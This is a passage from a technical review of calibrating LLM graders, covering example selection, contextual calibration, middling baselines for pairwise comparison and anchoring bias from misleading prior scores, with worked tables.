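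Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no human labels. They replace the input with meaningless text such as "N/A" and record the probability the model gives each answer. They then divide the model's probabilities for real inputs by these and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a grader gives "N/A" a 62% chance of passing and an essay 60%. Dividing the essay's pass probability by 62% and its fail probability by 38%, then rescaling, gives the essay a 48% chance of passing, so the verdict changes to a fail. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* describes a similar method by Asato and colleagues for numerical scores, which estimates the numbers a model is biased toward by having it generate random ones.

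Such corrections can remove a bias that comes from the prompt, but they don't match the grader to the raters' standard for passing. Giving a blank input a 50% probability of passing is an arbitrary choice, and a school whose teachers pass nearly everybody needs a different cut-off.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B as a grader that decided whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. It graded the same 200 answers from each of two datasets with different sets of four examples. The table compares its pass rates with those of two human annotators, whose disagreements were settled by another model.

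| Verdicts in the examples | Passed, NExT-QA | Passed, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, three fails | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two of each, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three passes, one fail | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Example sets made up mostly of passing answers made the grader far too generous, while sets of mostly failing answers had almost no effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model was already biased towards passing answers, so the failing examples first had to offset that bias.

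We can also calculate d′, the measure that Cesare and Dickinson used for observation, from the published counts to check whether the generous grader had become worse at telling good answers from bad. With mostly passing examples, d′ is 0.84 on NExT-QA and 0.71 on MSVD-QA. With the other three sets of examples, it ranges from 0.43 to 0.93 on NExT-QA and from 0.56 to 0.95 on MSVD-QA. Discrimination was poor throughout. The skewed examples moved the cut-off, as they had with GPT-3, but didn't make discrimination noticeably worse.

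This experiment had only one set of examples skewed in each direction, and the mostly passing set also contained a different mix of question types. We would need more sets, and more than one small model, to establish that the bias only makes graders generous. People also passed 57% and 64% of the answers, so a balanced set of examples was close to the true pass rate. If teachers pass 90% of essays, we can't tell from these results whether half or 90% of the examples should be passes.

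The order of the level descriptions can affect scores too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six graders on four datasets and found that they favoured descriptions in certain positions in the rubric, though the favoured position varied by model. The order of the criteria also had an effect when a prompt listed several. The paper proposes grading each item several times with the descriptions rearranged, so that each score appears equally often in each position.

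### Why a middling comparison point works best

Pairwise graders need a different kind of anchor. Comparing every pair of chatbots takes many comparisons, so popular benchmarks compare each chatbot with the same baseline model and rank the chatbots by how often they beat it. Designers often choose a very strong or very weak baseline.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 models as the anchor, using 750 user requests and five graders. They compared the resulting rankings with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

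Depending on the grader, tau was 0.18 to 0.31 lower with the worst baseline than with the best. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so even a drop of 0.18 puts about 21 more pairs in the wrong order. Choosing a bad baseline lowered tau by as much as choosing a bad grader did. When the graders compared every pair of models directly, the best grader's tau was 0.51 and the worst one's was 0.33.

The best and worst models made the least useful baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so comparisons with o3 on those requests couldn't show which of the other models was better.

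A small example shows why a mid-strength baseline works best. Suppose a contestant's chance of beating an opponent is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If contestant A has a strength of 1.5 and B has a strength of 1, A beats B 60% of the time. The table shows how A and B each do on 100 requests against three baselines, with strengths of 19, 1 and 1/19.

| Baseline | A wins | B wins | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
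|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 7.3% | 5.0% | 2.3 points | 3.4 points |
| Middling | 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 points | 7.0 points |
| Very weak | 96.6% | 95.0% | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |

Against the middling baseline, the difference is 1.4 times its standard error. Against the very strong one it is only 0.7 times, so matching the middling baseline's precision would take more than four times as many requests. (The standard errors assume that the two contestants' results are independent.)

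Don-Yehiya and colleagues make a similar calculation from their data. They call a request informative for two contestants if the contestants get different results against the baseline. On average, 45% of requests were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the best baseline on this measure. To detect that one contestant does better on 55% of the informative requests, a benchmark would need about 1,370 requests with o3 or 1,010 with o3 Mini. Their benchmark has 750 requests, too few to reliably separate close competitors with either baseline.

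Whether a baseline is middling depends on which models are being compared. One that suits a mixed group will be too weak for comparing the strongest models. A pilot with ten requests was enough to identify the least informative baselines. For two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair directly, which requires no more comparisons than using a separate baseline.

### Choosing a set of anchors

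These results are compatible because the anchors do different jobs. A baseline splits work into winners and losers, and the split is most informative when the baseline is near the middle of the quality range. This fits the finding by Don-Yehiya and colleagues that the strongest model made the worst baseline. A full-mark reference answer, which worked best for Li and colleagues, helps the grader find mistakes and leaves the rest of the scale for weaker answers. The theory section recommends scored examples that lie far apart because they have to show how quality converts into marks, which requires points near both ends of the scale.

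The experiments with weights and anchor papers suggest that the examples should span the range of work the grader will see but go no further. Examples for grading nine-year-olds' essays, for instance, should be written by nine-year-olds. An example from outside that range is still valid if the target raters scored it, but it uses prompt space on a part of the scale where no essay will fall, and it may squeeze the other scores together.

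Using only one example is risky. Besides the pull that Li and colleagues observed, Zhao and colleagues found that adding one example to a 14-way classification task lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 36% to 26%, because the model tended to repeat the example's label. In Ahmad and colleagues' larger test on NExT-QA, the pass rate ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which single example they used. With four examples, excluding the skewed set, it ranged from 54% to 58%. The model that wrote the answers saw the same examples, so not all of this variation came from the grader.

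The case for using many more examples is weaker. GPT-3 remained sensitive to the choice of examples even when given 16, and adding similar essays didn't help in the Austrian study described earlier. No experiment here varies the number of human-scored examples and reports how the grader's signed bias changes, so the evidence supports using several examples but doesn't show how many.

Varying the order of the example essays is safer than searching for the best order. With essays marked 2, 4 and 6, three prompts are enough to put each mark in each position once: 2, 4, 6; then 4, 6, 2; then 6, 2, 4. Averaging the grader's three scores should cancel a simple bias towards the last example. It won't cancel a bias towards a common mark, so the set shouldn't contain four 6s and one 2 unless the designer has checked the effect on the average score.

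The source of the scores matters most for calibration, as the differences between the states in Linn and colleagues' study illustrate, but it has been tested least. In Lail and Markham's study, the model itself scored the good and poor examples, and models also produced the weaker references in Li and colleagues' study. None of these studies included the two-panel experiment proposed in the theory section.

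### Whether reasoning about an anchor removes the bias

The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* reports that people's estimates typically move towards an anchor even when they deliberately try to resist it. Reasoning may therefore not protect a grader from a misleading anchor, even if the grader checks whether the example is relevant before relying on it.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality, scored from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores than they did without this note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage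 points. Llama-3.1-8B's average barely changed.

For the models whose probabilities Kapetanovic and colleagues examined, adding the note had a marked effect, but changing the number in it made comparatively little further difference. The models may have responded to the indication that somebody had already rejected the text, rather than moving a fixed fraction of the way towards the earlier score. That would be somewhat reasonable, since the prompt didn't reveal that the score was random.

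Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried chain-of-thought grading and a warning to disregard the note. Neither reduced the effect with the model and scoring task they used for this test. The warning did improve accuracy in a separate classification task with company data, so it may still be worth trying. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning does not reliably prevent anchoring, because their graders wrote detailed feedback before every score and the scores still clustered around the reference. But the study had no condition without feedback, so the clustering might have been worse without it.

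*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) provides the contrary evidence, though it studied questions containing misleading hints instead of grading. A method that made models reason explicitly generally reduced the hints' influence, but not for a Qwen model on numerical questions, which most resemble scoring. No remedy in the study reduced the effect by more than about 10%.

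In all these tests, the model has to resist an irrelevant number. A designer more often wants the grader to rely on good examples and discount bad ones, and whether reasoning can help with that depends on what else is in the prompt. Suppose the prompt has five example essays with sensible marks, except that a typing error gives the best one a 2. A grader that compares the examples with each other could notice the mistake. But if all five marks come from a panel that is two points too generous, they are consistent with each other, and comparing the examples won't reveal the problem.
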